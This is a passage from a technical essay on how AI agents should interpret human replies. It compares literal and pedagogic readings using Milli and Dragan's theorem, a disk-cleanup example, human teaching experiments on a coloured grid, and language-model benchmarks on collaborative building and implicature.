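The theorem doesn't support taking words at face value. An agent that does so stays at even odds after "the database", so at *L* = 2 it would hold off and earn nothing, whereas the literal reader earns something with both kinds of operator. Other papers use "literal" to mean something closer to taking words at face value. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) objects to literal interpretation because it ignores what else the person might have said, which the literal reading here takes into account. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a "pragmatic" model outperformed a "literal" one on people's language feedback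 (p = 0.019). This result doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, because the "pragmatic" model isn't defined as a best response to a human who teaches a literal robot.

### Worst case and average

An agent chooses how to read a human's replies, but not which human it works with. It therefore never faces the theorem's most quoted comparison, between the two mismatched pairs, because those pairs contain different humans. By the definition of a best response, the reading that matches the human does at least as well as the other, whether the human is literal or pedagogic.

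The ranking does show which reader has the better worst case. The lower of the literal reader's payoffs with the two humans is U(H0, R0), and the lower of the pedagogic reader's is U(H0, R1), which is never higher. In the storage example at *L* = 5, these are 0 and −1/3. An agent that doesn't know which kind of operator it has and wants to guard against the worse possibility should read literally.

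An agent that serves many operators may care more about its average. Let a share *s* of repliers be pedagogic, and assume that the share is the same for both intents. Deleting after "the database" then earns on average

$$s\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{L}{18}\right) + (1-s)\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{L}{6}\right) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{L}{6} + \tfrac{sL}{9}$$

Holding off earns 0. For *L* between 3 and 9, deleting is therefore better when

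$$s > 1.5 - \frac{4.5}{L}$$

At *L* = 5 the pedagogic reading has the better average only if more than 60% of repliers are pedagogic. This threshold is just over 21% at *L* = 3.5 and nearly 94% at *L* = 8. By the theorem, the four payoffs have the same order at all three values of *L*, so an agent can't determine from the order alone which reading will do better on average. It also needs the sizes of the gaps between the payoffs and an estimate of *s*.

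The noisy column of Malik and colleagues' table gives another example. Compared with the literal reading, the pedagogic reading raises the success rate by about 22 percentage points with a teacher and lowers it by about 7.5 with a non-teacher, so it has the better average if more than about 26% of the humans teach. A designer who looked only at the worst case would choose the literal reading, which succeeds 48% of the time with a non-teacher, compared with 41% for the pedagogic reading. If half the humans were teachers, that choice would lower the overall success rate from 69% to 62%.

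A cautious designer might judge each reading by the most payoff it can lose compared with the right reading for the same operator, rather than by its lowest payoff. In the storage example at *L* = 5, the literal reader loses 2/9 with a pedagogic operator and the pedagogic reader loses 1/3 with a literal one, so the literal reading still looks safer. At *L* = 3.5, the literal reader loses 0.31 and the pedagogic reader only 0.08. The preference switches at *L* = 4.5. "Safer" in Milli and Dragan's sense refers to how low the payoff can fall, and doesn't count the payoff missed when the agent leaves useful work undone.

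If the agent knows *s*, it doesn't have to choose one reading. It can use the average replier model, in which an operator with intent B says "the database" with probability *s*/9 + (1 − *s*)/3, and act on the resulting belief. In this game, the agent then deletes exactly when deleting is better on average.

### Goals a literal reader can't be told about

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, object that a literal reader has a weakness of its own, which is that the human may be unable to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. For the first shape, the human's next block has to go at the side. The second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A literal robot that sees a block go to the side knows that everyone who wants the first shape would do this, and that half of those who want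 the second would too. If it gave the first shape a probability of *b* beforehand, its new belief is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the belief can't go any higher however rational the robot takes the human to be. If *b* starts below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2. The robot then builds the second shape whether the human puts the block at the side or on top, so a human who wants the first shape can't stop it.

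The storage example also limits how confident a literal reader can become. An operator who wants only the database protected has one true reply, which raises a literal reader's belief in A to 3/4. At *L* = 5, deletion requires a belief above 5/6, so none of the three available replies will get a literal reader to free the space. A pedagogic reader's belief would reach 9/10, and it would free the space.

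Lazarski and Fisac argue that the pedagogic reading gives the human more control over the outcome whether or not the robot's model of the human is accurate. I think this holds only for humans who know how the robot will interpret them. Suppose the first shape has a prior of 0.3. The literal robot always builds the second shape and succeeds 70% of the time. If a pedagogic human signals the second shape by always putting her block on top, a pedagogic robot succeeds every time. But a literal human who wants the second shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then confidently builds the first. She has changed what it builds, but by accident and for the worse. Across both shapes, the pedagogic robot succeeds with literal humans 65% of the time.

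The four success rates, 100%, 70%, 70% and 65%, are in the order the theorem predicts. The pedagogic reading gains 30 points with a teacher and loses 5 with a non-teacher, so it has the better average if more than one human in seven is pedagogic. The tradeoff is different when the mistaken action destroys backups.

In conversation, an operator can often get past the ceiling by being more explicit. "Only the database" rules out intent B, and a follow-up question about the backups would too. The humans in the cooking and block-building tasks can't do either, so these games test the literal reading more harshly than a text conversation would.

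### What the proof takes for granted

The second line of the proof assumes that the human does no worse by teaching. This assumption can fail even with a well-meaning operator, because teaching takes effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract the user's costs, such as the work of writing an answer, from the shared payoff. Suppose that a pedagogic operator's thinking about how the agent will read the reply lowers the payoff by 0.05. At *L* = 5 a literal agent holds off after every reply, so the extra thought achieves nothing. U(H1, R0) is then −0.05, below the payoff of 0 with a literal operator. The two mismatched pairs stay in the same order, since −0.05 is better than −1/3, but they would swap if teaching lowered the payoff by more than 1/3.

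Teaching can also go wrong when the teacher expects a different kind of pupil. H1 has to do well with a *literal* robot, but a person used to teaching other people might rely on the robot to notice what she leaves out, and a literal robot will infer less from the omission than she intended. Fisac and colleagues mention the related difficulty that a signal may have more than one workable meaning. If a human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, matching the colours works, but so does swapping them, provided both players follow the same convention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise describe their optimal pair of policies as the best two players can do if they coordinate perfectly in advance, which an operator and an agent normally haven't done.

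The payoff has to be the same for both players, because the first and third lines are about the robot's payoff and the second is about the human's. If the agent earned points for freed disk space and lost none for deleted backups, its best response would be to delete after every reply. The first and third inequalities would then hold for the agent's score and the second for the operator's, so they couldn't be chained together.

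A best response also requires the right prior, which is easy to overlook because both readings start from the same one. Suppose nine operators in ten have intent A, but the agent gives A and B even odds. At *L* = 5 the literal reader still holds off and earns 0. The pedagogic reader still deletes after "the database", and with literal operators it earns

$$0.9 - 5 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.73$$

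The pedagogic reading is now far better with either kind of operator, and the mismatch that comes last in the theorem's ranking does better than the one that comes second. The theorem still holds, because the agent that reads literally is no longer R0, which would know how common each intent is. An agent that starts out too suspicious can therefore do better with the pedagogic reading, because reading replies too boldly partly offsets its suspicion.

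The ranking covers two exact human policies and the best responses to them, so it gives no guarantee for a person who is only roughly like H0 or H1. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can produce a large error in the reward the robot infers. Under further assumptions, the paper shows that the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In its experiments, the inferred rewards improved as the model came closer to the actual behaviour.

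## Literal and pedagogic readings tested on human teaching data

Milli and Dragan's theorem describes robots that respond perfectly to the humans they expect. Real people don't match any model exactly, so Milli and Dragan also tested both readings on data from an experiment in which volunteers moved a marker across a coloured grid. The volunteers were giving demonstrations rather than answering questions, and they couldn't use words.

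The inference problem is still the same, so the data can show whether a plausible model of teaching leads to correct conclusions about actual teachers. The accuracy figures don't transfer to operators' replies, because a path consists of many small moves that can each gain or lose points, whereas an operator usually gives one reply with little effort and can write "orange is safe". Words are not always easier to interpret than demonstrations, however. In the teaching game of *Show or Tell?* (2020), differences in how teacher and learner perceived things impaired language more than demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

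### The coloured grid

Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 60 people online for this task in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). A yellow goal tile was worth ten points and ended the round, and white tiles were worth zero. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions, or rules for awarding points. Each point earned a bonus of two cents.

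Everyone first practised as a learner, finding out by trial and error which colours were safe and then using that knowledge on a new grid. In the main part, the experimenters told them which colours were safe and had them play one round under each reward function. One group earned points only for their own moves. The experimenters also told the other group that another person would watch their path, without seeing the points, and then play on a different grid. This learner's points would be added to their own bonus. After two exclusions for missing data, each group had 29 people.

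People who were teaching a learner took odd-looking routes. They crossed a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. On average they revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 in the other group. They earned just as many points, so teaching in this task had little downside except the extra time. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching it, also learned the colours better from their paths than from the other group's.

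### Reading the paths

Milli and Dragan took their models of the human from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal human chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability

$$P(a \mid s, r) \;\propto\; e^{\,Q_r(s,a)/\tau}$$

where *Q* is the score she can expect after that action if she plays well from then on, and the temperature τ sets how erratic she is. The literal reader starts with a belief of 1/8 in each reward function and updates after every move as if this human had made it.

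The pedagogic human earns a bonus whenever the literal reader's belief in the true reward function rises. If *b* is that belief, her reward for a move is

$$r' = r + \kappa\,(b_{t+1} - b_t)$$

and κ sets how much she cares about teaching. Over a whole path the intermediate beliefs cancel, so apart from discounting the total bonus is κ times the final belief minus 1/8. A detour is therefore worth making only if it leaves the reader surer of the truth at the end. The pedagogic reader updates as if the path came from this human.

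After the last move, each reader guesses the reward function it finds most probable. A guess counts as correct only if it gets all three colours right, which a random guess would do one time in eight. With real people, the four pairings came out in this order:

| Person | Reading | Rank in the theorem | Rank with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogic | 1 | 2 |
| Teaching | Literal | 2 | 1 |
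| Not teaching | Literal | 3 | 3 |
| Not teaching | Pedagogic | 4 | 4 |

Surprisingly, the top two rows show that the literal reader did at least as well as the pedagogic reader even with people who were trying to teach. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the pedagogic reading is worse with teachers, only that it lacked the expected advantage. Milli and Dragan did find a significant difference between the two mismatched pairs, in the direction the theorem predicts. But those pairs contain different people, and the teachers' paths were more informative to begin with.

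The pedagogic reader worked as intended on simulated teachers, where it beat the literal reader, so the real teachers must have differed from the model in some way.

### Teachers who didn't teach

Milli and Dragan first guessed that some people in the teaching group hadn't really taught, so they checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% (26 out of 29) of the people who played only for themselves, and the pedagogic model for 70.0% of those asked to teach. No whole number out of 29 gives 70.0%, but 21 out of 30 does, so the analysis may include someone whom Ho and colleagues had excluded. Because the group is so small, the share of such teachers in general whom the pedagogic model fits better could plausibly be from about 52% to 83%. The method also wrongly classified three people who had nobody to teach as teachers.

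The next simulation drew 70% of the demonstrations from the pedagogic model and the rest from the literal one. The pedagogic reader's accuracy fell by ten points to 90%, while the literal reader's hardly changed. If the pedagogic reader is almost always right about simulated teachers, it is right about only two in three simulated non-teachers, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9.

People might also switch between teaching and simply playing within a single path. To allow for this, Milli and Dragan let each move come from the pedagogic model with probability α and from the literal model otherwise:

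$$P_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s, r) = \alpha\,P_{\text{pedagogic}}(a \mid s, r) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{literal}}(a \mid s, r)$$

The best single value for the teaching group was α = 0.5. When every simulated person had this value, the pedagogic reader was still right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had the value estimated for one real teacher, the reader's accuracy fell back to 90%. The individual estimates tended to cluster into two groups, so 0.5 describes few of the real teachers.

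It makes sense that variation between people does more harm than variation within a path. Suppose a path offers four chances to signal deliberately. Someone who takes each chance with probability 1/2 will signal at least once 94% of the time. If instead half the people always teach and half never do, half of the paths contain no deliberate signal. An operator answering a single question has only one chance to signal, so the agent gets none of this averaging.

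Neither simulation fully explains the result. Even at 90%, the pedagogic reader was more accurate than the literal one, but with the real teachers it wasn't. The real teachers must therefore have departed from the pedagogic model in some further way, which Milli and Dragan couldn't identify. They favor the literal reading mainly because it seems robust to these unknown departures. The original experiments suggest what some of them might be. A few people took paths of more than 25 moves. In a companion experiment on teaching a goal's location, teachers swerved on their way to one of the goals more often than non-teachers, perhaps to make their final approach more obvious, although the model predicted no difference there.

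The models' settings could also matter. Milli and Dragan call the pedagogic model state of the art and tuned to human data, but Ho and colleagues chose its values in 2018 to make simulated paths look qualitatively like human ones, not to make a reader accurate. They used a temperature of 0.08 for somebody simply doing the task, which makes a move worth two points more than another about 70 billion times as likely. But their literal observer assumed a temperature of 3, which makes the same move only about twice as likely. A reader with that setting assumes people act very erratically, so it updates slowly. If Milli and Dragan's literal reader used it too, some of its robustness may come from assuming more noise, and a pedagogic reader that assumed more noise might also have done better.

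### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic reader a more accurate model of people did not make its inferences about real teachers more accurate. The model mixed literal and pedagogic moves, and it fitted the teachers far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model. In the storage example, by contrast, an agent that knew the share of pedagogic operators could average the two replier models and act on the result, and no other reading would do better.

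The storage example guaranteed a gain because every operator in it was defined as exactly literal or exactly pedagogic. Real teachers are neither, and much of the mixture's better fit may have had nothing to do with the colours. Even α = 0.01 and α = 0.99 fitted far better than the pure models, which suggests that each pure model gave some moves almost no probability. Mixing in 1% of the other model is enough to prevent that. But if a strange move is about equally improbable under all eight reward functions, raising its probability under all of them doesn't change the reader's belief, because Bayes' rule shifts belief only when a move is more probable under some reward functions than others.

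Milli and Dragan therefore distinguish two scores for a model *m* of how people choose signals. Write θ for what the person wants and *x* for the signal, such as a path or a reply. The *predictive likelihood* is the probability the model gives to the observed signals, and the *inferential likelihood* is the probability it gives to the true θ after Bayes' rule:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}(m) = \prod_i m(x_i \mid \theta_i) \qquad\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{inf}}(m) = \prod_i b_m(\theta_i \mid x_i)$$

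Both products run over all the observations, and $b_m(\theta \mid x)$ is the belief in θ that a reader using model *m* has after seeing *x*.

They prove with nine invented observations that a model can do better on the first score and worse on the second. Two intents, θ₁ and θ₂, have equal priors, and there are three possible signals:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations with θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
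| Observations with θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, given θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, given θ₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, given θ₂ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 has a predictive likelihood of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times that of Model 2, which is (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵. Only the three observations of x₂ affect the inferential likelihood, because under both models x₁ and x₃ can each come from only one intent. Model 1 gives each intent a probability of 1/2 after x₂, so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model 2 gives θ₁ a probability of 1/3 and θ₂ a probability of 2/3. One of the three observations came from θ₁ and two from θ₂, so its inferential likelihood is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, which is higher than Model 1's. The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which doesn't match the data and would give about 0.099, reversing the comparison.

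In the example, Model 1's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the data. It does worse than Model 2 only because the prior is wrong, which the paper doesn't discuss. θ₂ is twice as common as θ₁ in the data, and Model 2's error happens to compensate for the wrong prior. With the correct priors of 1/3 for θ₁ and 2/3 for θ₂, Model 1 scores 4/27, or about 0.148, and Model 2 scores 16/125, or 0.128. A wrong prior can't explain the result of the grid experiment, where every person played every reward function once and the equal priors were correct.

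Better prediction can still go with worse inference when the prior is right, provided that both models are wrong. Take six operators from the storage example, three with intent A (protect the database) and three with intent B (protect the backups too). Suppose all six are literal, and that their replies match the expected frequencies exactly. The three with intent A say "the database", and those with intent B give one of the three replies each. Now compare the pedagogic replier model with a lopsided one, which has the right probability for "the database" but wrongly assumes that operators say "the backups" nine times as often as "both":

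| Replier model | "The database" under B | "The backups" under B | "Both" under B | Predictive likelihood | Belief in A after "the database" | Inferential likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0.022 | 9/10 | 0.073 |
| Lopsided | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/15 | 0.013 | 3/4 | 0.105 |

The pedagogic model predicts the replies better, but the lopsided model supports better inferences. The lopsided model's error is in two replies that both prove B, so it never affects a belief. The pedagogic model's error is in the one ambiguous reply. Because of that error, at *L* = 5 an agent using the pedagogic model loses 1/3 on average with literal operators, as before, while an agent using the lopsided model holds off and loses nothing.

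A developer choosing between replier models should therefore test the conclusions they lead to, which requires replies from people whose intent is known. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting a model to the inferential likelihood directly, but warn that this is much harder to optimise because each belief depends on a sum over every possible intent. The sum is manageable with two intents, or with the eight reward functions in the grid, but could be an obstacle for an agent that considers thousands of combinations of files. A model that predicts people better may still lead to better conclusions in most cases, as in the experiments of the 2022 paper on misspecified human models, and the nine observations show only that this isn't guaranteed.

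### People reading the same paths

The same demonstrations provide the strongest evidence against a general preference for the literal reading. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which new participants each watched one of the 464 paths and judged whether each colour was safe. Only half of them read that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe.

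Paths from the teaching group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, and being told that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied them by 1.14 (p < 0.05). For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, being told this would raise accuracy to about 82%. The gain is small, but it is in the opposite direction from Milli and Dragan's result.

The instruction also did no apparent harm when it was false. The theorem predicts that a pedagogic reader will do no better than a literal one with people who aren't teaching, but Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction between the instruction and the type of path (p = 0.52). The instruction may have made observers more attentive whatever they were watching. Observers who weren't given the instruction may also have suspected a lesson anyway when they saw somebody loop between two colours. In either case, the experiment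 wouldn't cleanly compare the two readings.

*Communication in Action* also tested simulated observers on the human paths. It compares the probability these observers gave to the right answer for each colour, whereas Milli and Dragan counted correct guesses about all three. Ho and colleagues say the human results follow the same general pattern as the simulated ones, which suggests that their pedagogic observer did better on human data than Milli and Dragan's did. The two papers use different models and scoring, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But their differing results make it hard to treat the literal reader's success as a general fact about how people teach, especially since both analyses use the same 58 or so people on the same grid.

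Ho and colleagues also built an observer that starts out unsure whether the demonstrator is teaching and infers this from the path. It became more likely to infer teaching from the teaching group's paths, but the effect was small (a coefficient of 0.09). A path of many moves gives such an observer far more evidence than a one-line reply would give an agent.

### Other wrong assumptions about people

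A reader can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger bag will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

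In their experiments, a simulated human picked the best available path across a grid with lava, and the robot had a wrong list of the paths the human could have picked. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot's belief often shifted too little to change what it did. Some errors cancelled out on average, because swapping the two lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one whenever both lists contain the best path and one list includes the other. The worst losses occurred when the lists overlapped only partly and the best path was on the robot's list but not the human's. In a separate test, the simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so crossed some lava to get there. The robot assumed that the human had rejected a path that avoided the lava, so it learned badly wrong values.

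Reading literally does not prevent this error, since a literal reader will also misread an operator who has never heard of the nightly exports folder. All the humans in these tests were simulated, so the tests show how severe the error can be but not how often real people cause it.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, propose a partial remedy for robots that people correct by pushing them. Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another, so a correction with probability 0.001 under one goal and 0.0001 under each of the others still favors the first goal over each of them by 10 to 1. Their robot also checks whether the correction makes sense under any goal it knows, and learns less if it doesn't. In a study with a robot arm, the check reduced unintended learning. An agent could likewise learn less from a reply that fits none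 of the intents it has considered, and ask again.

Recent theory helps explain why a stronger assumption about people is risky. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) compares the reward functions that remain possible under different assumptions about the person who supplied the data. Assuming the person acted optimally leaves strictly fewer candidates than assuming the person fell somewhat short, even if the stronger assumption is false. Where possible, the paper recommends narrowing the set by collecting more feedback rather than by assuming more, which for an agent would mean asking another question.

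A correct model of a person can also go out of date. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies an algorithm that advises somebody who learns from experience, and shows that an initially accurate estimate of that person becomes inaccurate as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer what somebody wants while they are still learning, and points out that much earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumes their behaviour is fixed. Operators may change similarly. An operator who lost a folder because they didn't mention it will probably write longer lists afterwards, and a replier model fitted to their earlier answers will then infer too little from what they leave out.

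Milli and Dragan recommend making robots easier to teach instead of having them assume more about the teacher. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach. The teacher selects informative tasks and feedback, while the likelihood of each piece of feedback depends only on how good a choice it is for the person's goal, as in a literal reading. An agent that asks questions could make teaching easier in a simpler way, by telling the operator before they answer what it will do with any folder they don't mention.

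## Language models told to read literally or pragmatically

Milli and Dragan's readers applied Bayes' rule to an explicit model of the replier. An agent built on a language model usually has no explicit replier model, and its designers influence how it reads replies mainly through training and written instructions. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested the effect of instructions in *Flout at Your Own Risk*. They told a language model either to take messages at face value or to think about what the speaker meant, and measured how much of a shared task it completed.

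### Three directors and a builder

The task is to copy a structure of large Lego blocks on a three-by-three grid, up to three layers high. Three *directors* each see one side of the target. A *builder* sees only the board and must rely on what the directors say. People have played this game with real blocks, but VanderHoeven and colleagues ran it in a text-only simulator with language models in all four roles.

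A game lasts 20 turns. Each turn, each of the three directors sends a message, and the builder follows one of the messages by placing or removing a single block. The move fails if it is illegal, for instance because nothing supports the block. Some games start with an empty board and others with part of the target already in place.

The builder can also use its turn to ask for clarification instead of moving. In an excerpt from a game between people, the builder asked at least seven questions in the half-minute before removing one block. A software builder that asked that many would use over a third of the game doing so.

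Each turn gets a correctness score from 0 to 6. A failed move scores 0, a request for clarification 1, and a legal move 2 plus up to four more points, for example for putting the right block in the right place. *Completion* is the share of the target's blocks that are in the right place, and the main measure is the gain in completion from start to end. The gain can be negative because the builder sometimes removes correct blocks.

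In half of the conditions, the builder had a "move exploration tool", which works out a move from each director's message and estimates how much closer that move would bring the board to the target. The builder then makes the move with the best estimate. VanderHoeven and colleagues describe this as an approximation of pragmatic listening. But the tool also gives the builder information about the target that the messages may not contain. An agent clearing a server could simulate a deletion to see how much space it would free, but the simulation wouldn't show whether the operator would mind.

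The literal prompt told the builder to read each message "at face value" and to disregard the director's intent. The pragmatic prompt told it to infer what it could and to consider which director was most informative, whether anything was false, misleading or off topic, and whether any words were unclear. These questions follow the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant and clear, and say as much as the listener needs. A baseline builder got neither prompt.

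The prompts match the literal and pedagogic readings only loosely. The literal reading considers what else the speaker could truthfully have said, but the literal prompt discourages this. The pragmatic prompt tells the builder to check the quality of a message, but not to consider what the director would have said if the target were different. The builder would need to do that to treat what the director left unsaid as evidence. Reading a message as exhaustive would often be wrong in this game anyway, since each director knows only one wall.

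### Completion gains

A GPT-4.1-mini builder working alone, with all three views and a list of legal moves based on the real target, gained 62.4 percentage points and finished with 92% of the structure complete. When it worked from directors' messages, it gained only 10.1 points, even though everyone could see all three views. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from communication. The table shows the same builder's gains in the actual game, where each director saw one view. Each figure is an average over 40 games, and each p-value compares the prompt with the baseline in the same column.

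| Builder's prompt | GPT-4.1-mini directors, with tool | GPT-4.1-mini directors, no tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, with tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Literal | 6.4 (p = 0.46) | 2.3 (p = 0.34) | 5.9 (p = 0.30) | 4.5 (p = 0.39) |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 (p ≈ 0.05) | −0.1 (p = 0.13) | 8.4 (p = 0.74) | 4.7 (p = 0.51) |

Only one of the eight comparisons comes close to statistical significance. In that comparison, with GPT-4.1-mini directors and the tool, the pragmatic prompt added 2.9 points to the baseline, or about two-thirds of a cell per game, since a target has 21 to 25 filled cells. Even if the prompts had no effect, eight independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of 0.05 or lower about a third of the time. These comparisons aren't fully independent, since two prompts share each baseline, but the risk of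 a chance result is roughly the same. The 40 games also used only 20 structures, each played twice, so they provide less information than games on 40 different structures.

The result also depends on how the prompts are worded. VanderHoeven and colleagues rewrote both prompts twice and tried each version on one structure per starting condition, with GPT-4.1-mini in every role. With the tool, the pragmatic prompt did better in one rewording, by 6.8 points to 4.5, and the literal prompt did better in the other, by 9.3 to 4.8. They conclude that their trends hold when the prompts are reworded, but which prompt did better changed from one rewording to the other.

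The tool made a clearer difference. With GPT-4.1-mini directors, it added 4.1 to 8.8 points, depending on the prompt (p < 0.001 in each case). The pragmatic prompt may also work better with the tool. Across four pairings of builder and directors, including two with other builder models, the pragmatic prompt beat the baseline in three with the tool but in only one without it. A builder that guesses what a director meant may need a way to check its guesses, though the differences without the tool are small enough to be noise.

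### Speakers who already write for a literal reader

The pragmatic prompt helped with GPT-4.1-mini directors but not with GPT-5.4-mini ones. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer model is a better pragmatic speaker, whose messages a literal reader can already interpret correctly. For example, if a director writes "Put a small red block on top of the blue one in the far left corner" and there is only one such place, only one move fits the words, so literal and pragmatic builders will both make it.

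The explanation requires more than a speaker who has a literal reader in mind. The pedagogic operator in the storage example has a literal reader in mind too, but after "the database" the two readings still give intent A different probabilities, 3/4 and 9/10. They agree only when the speaker says something that fits a single intent, such as "only the database".

The newer directors seem to write clearer messages, since the baseline gain without the tool is 5.4 points with them and 1.4 with the older ones. But with the tool, the literal builder didn't catch up with the pragmatic one, as it should have if the newer directors' messages suit a literal reader. The pragmatic prompt led the literal prompt by 2.3 points with the older directors and by 2.5 with the newer ones. It looks unnecessary with the newer directors only because the baseline improved from 5.8 to 7.9. The literal builder with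 the tool even did slightly worse with the newer directors, falling from 6.4 to 5.9. The standard errors are around 1.5 points, so none of these shifts means much on its own.

A high p-value also doesn't show that the prompt had no effect. With GPT-5.4-mini directors and the tool, the pragmatic prompt's advantage over the baseline was 0.5 points (p = 0.74), which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2.5 to 3.5. That interval includes the 2.9-point advantage seen with the older directors, so these games can't confirm the explanation, though it could be right.

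The experiment also had no human speakers, and VanderHoeven and colleagues make no specific claims about how models cooperate with people. With the GPT-4.1-mini builder, the GPT-5.4-mini directors wrote messages of 13 to 41 words. An operator who answers "contracts and payroll" uses three words, and Clark's merchants often thought a bare "yes" was enough. If clear messages make pragmatic reading unnecessary, pragmatic reading should matter most with terse repliers like these, whom the experiment didn't include.

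False and irrelevant messages were a bigger problem than ambiguous ones. Directors sometimes asked for a change when their wall was already complete. When the GPT-4.1-mini builder followed one of these directors, its moves succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 73% when it followed someone else. By contrast, when a director gave two instructions at once, the builder's removals succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 100% otherwise.

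Using a stronger builder, GPT-5.4-mini, cut the share of moves in the lowest score range from 23% to 9%, but raised the share in the highest range only from 24.7% to 25.8%. The stronger builder could more often find a legal move in a poor message, but it couldn't recover facts that the director had got wrong, and neither a literal nor a pragmatic reading helps with such errors.

### Indirect answers

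Other studies test how models interpret the language people use with each other. In linguistics, an *implicature* is something a speaker suggests without stating it. A reader under-reads by missing an implicature and over-reads by inferring something the speaker didn't mean.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 implicatures and had linguists check them. These include 144 from short exchanges written for research and 50 from recorded conversations. In one example, Bo asks whether Aya needs help, and she replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," which suggests that Bo could buy them. The models had to judge whether the implied belief was true or false. On the recorded conversations, they did worse than people and struggled to do better than guessing. The comparison is inexact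 because people rated each belief on a seven-point scale instead of judging it true or false.

A model can fail this test only by not accepting the implied belief, so all of these errors are under-reading. The strongest models matched people on sentences with "some", but correct answers are harder to interpret than errors, because in many cases models chose them without seeing the context or the speaker's words. They may have been choosing the belief that was plausible in general. In Bayesian terms, such a model relies on its prior and updates little on the reply.

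An earlier test in Korean had similar results. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) compares sentences whose form matches their purpose with indirect ones, such as a statement that serves as a request. Mistral-large got 84% of the direct items right and 56% of the indirect ones. Claude 3 Opus did about equally well on both, while the gap for the other models averaged 32 points. Most errors came from confusing a direct meaning with an indirect one. These models are now old, and some items were hard for everyone, including one that all 52 human participants and all 12 models got wrong.

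### More thinking and the word "some"

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much they write. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how this reasoning affects the way models read small logical words. They gave a model a sentence such as "Some boys play" and asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all boys play.

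In 30 of 40 open models, thinking reduced how often the model took "some" to mean "not all", or how often it took "or" to mean "not both". Four models showed the opposite effect, and the rest showed no reliable change or changed in only one answer format. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high lowered the rate of these readings by 20.6 percentage points for "some" and 18.8 for "or".

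The two readings in the storage example show how far this departs from Bayes' rule. Suppose all the boys or only some of them play, with equal probability, and the speaker can say only "some" or "all". If all of them play, a literal speaker says "some" half the time and a pedagogic speaker a quarter of the time. After "some", the probability of "not all" is therefore 2/3 under the literal reading and 4/5 under the pedagogic one. A model that learns nothing from the choice of word is taking it at face value. But a cautious model might also decline to conclude "not all" because 2/3 seems too low, and a yes-or-no question can't distinguish these two models.

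Kou and colleagues also cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at successive points and made it answer. It inferred "not all" in 36% of cases before any reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), and 1% by the end. The model tended to accept the ordinary meaning early and then reject it, apparently because it went on to check what strictly follows from the sentence.

Thinking had the opposite effect on answers that depend on context. On indirect answers to yes/no questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models tested got significantly worse. Thinking can therefore help an agent understand "I'd rather just go to bed" as a refusal, but make it less likely to infer from "some of the tests failed" that others passed.

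Results for one word also don't carry over to others. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing only "some" against "all" may overestimate a model's ability. In Kou and colleagues' results, the same test could also make a model look more literal than it is. With thinking, Qwen3-8B was slightly more likely (by 5.5 points) to take a weaker adjective such as "good" to mean "not excellent", but much less likely to take "some" to mean "not all".

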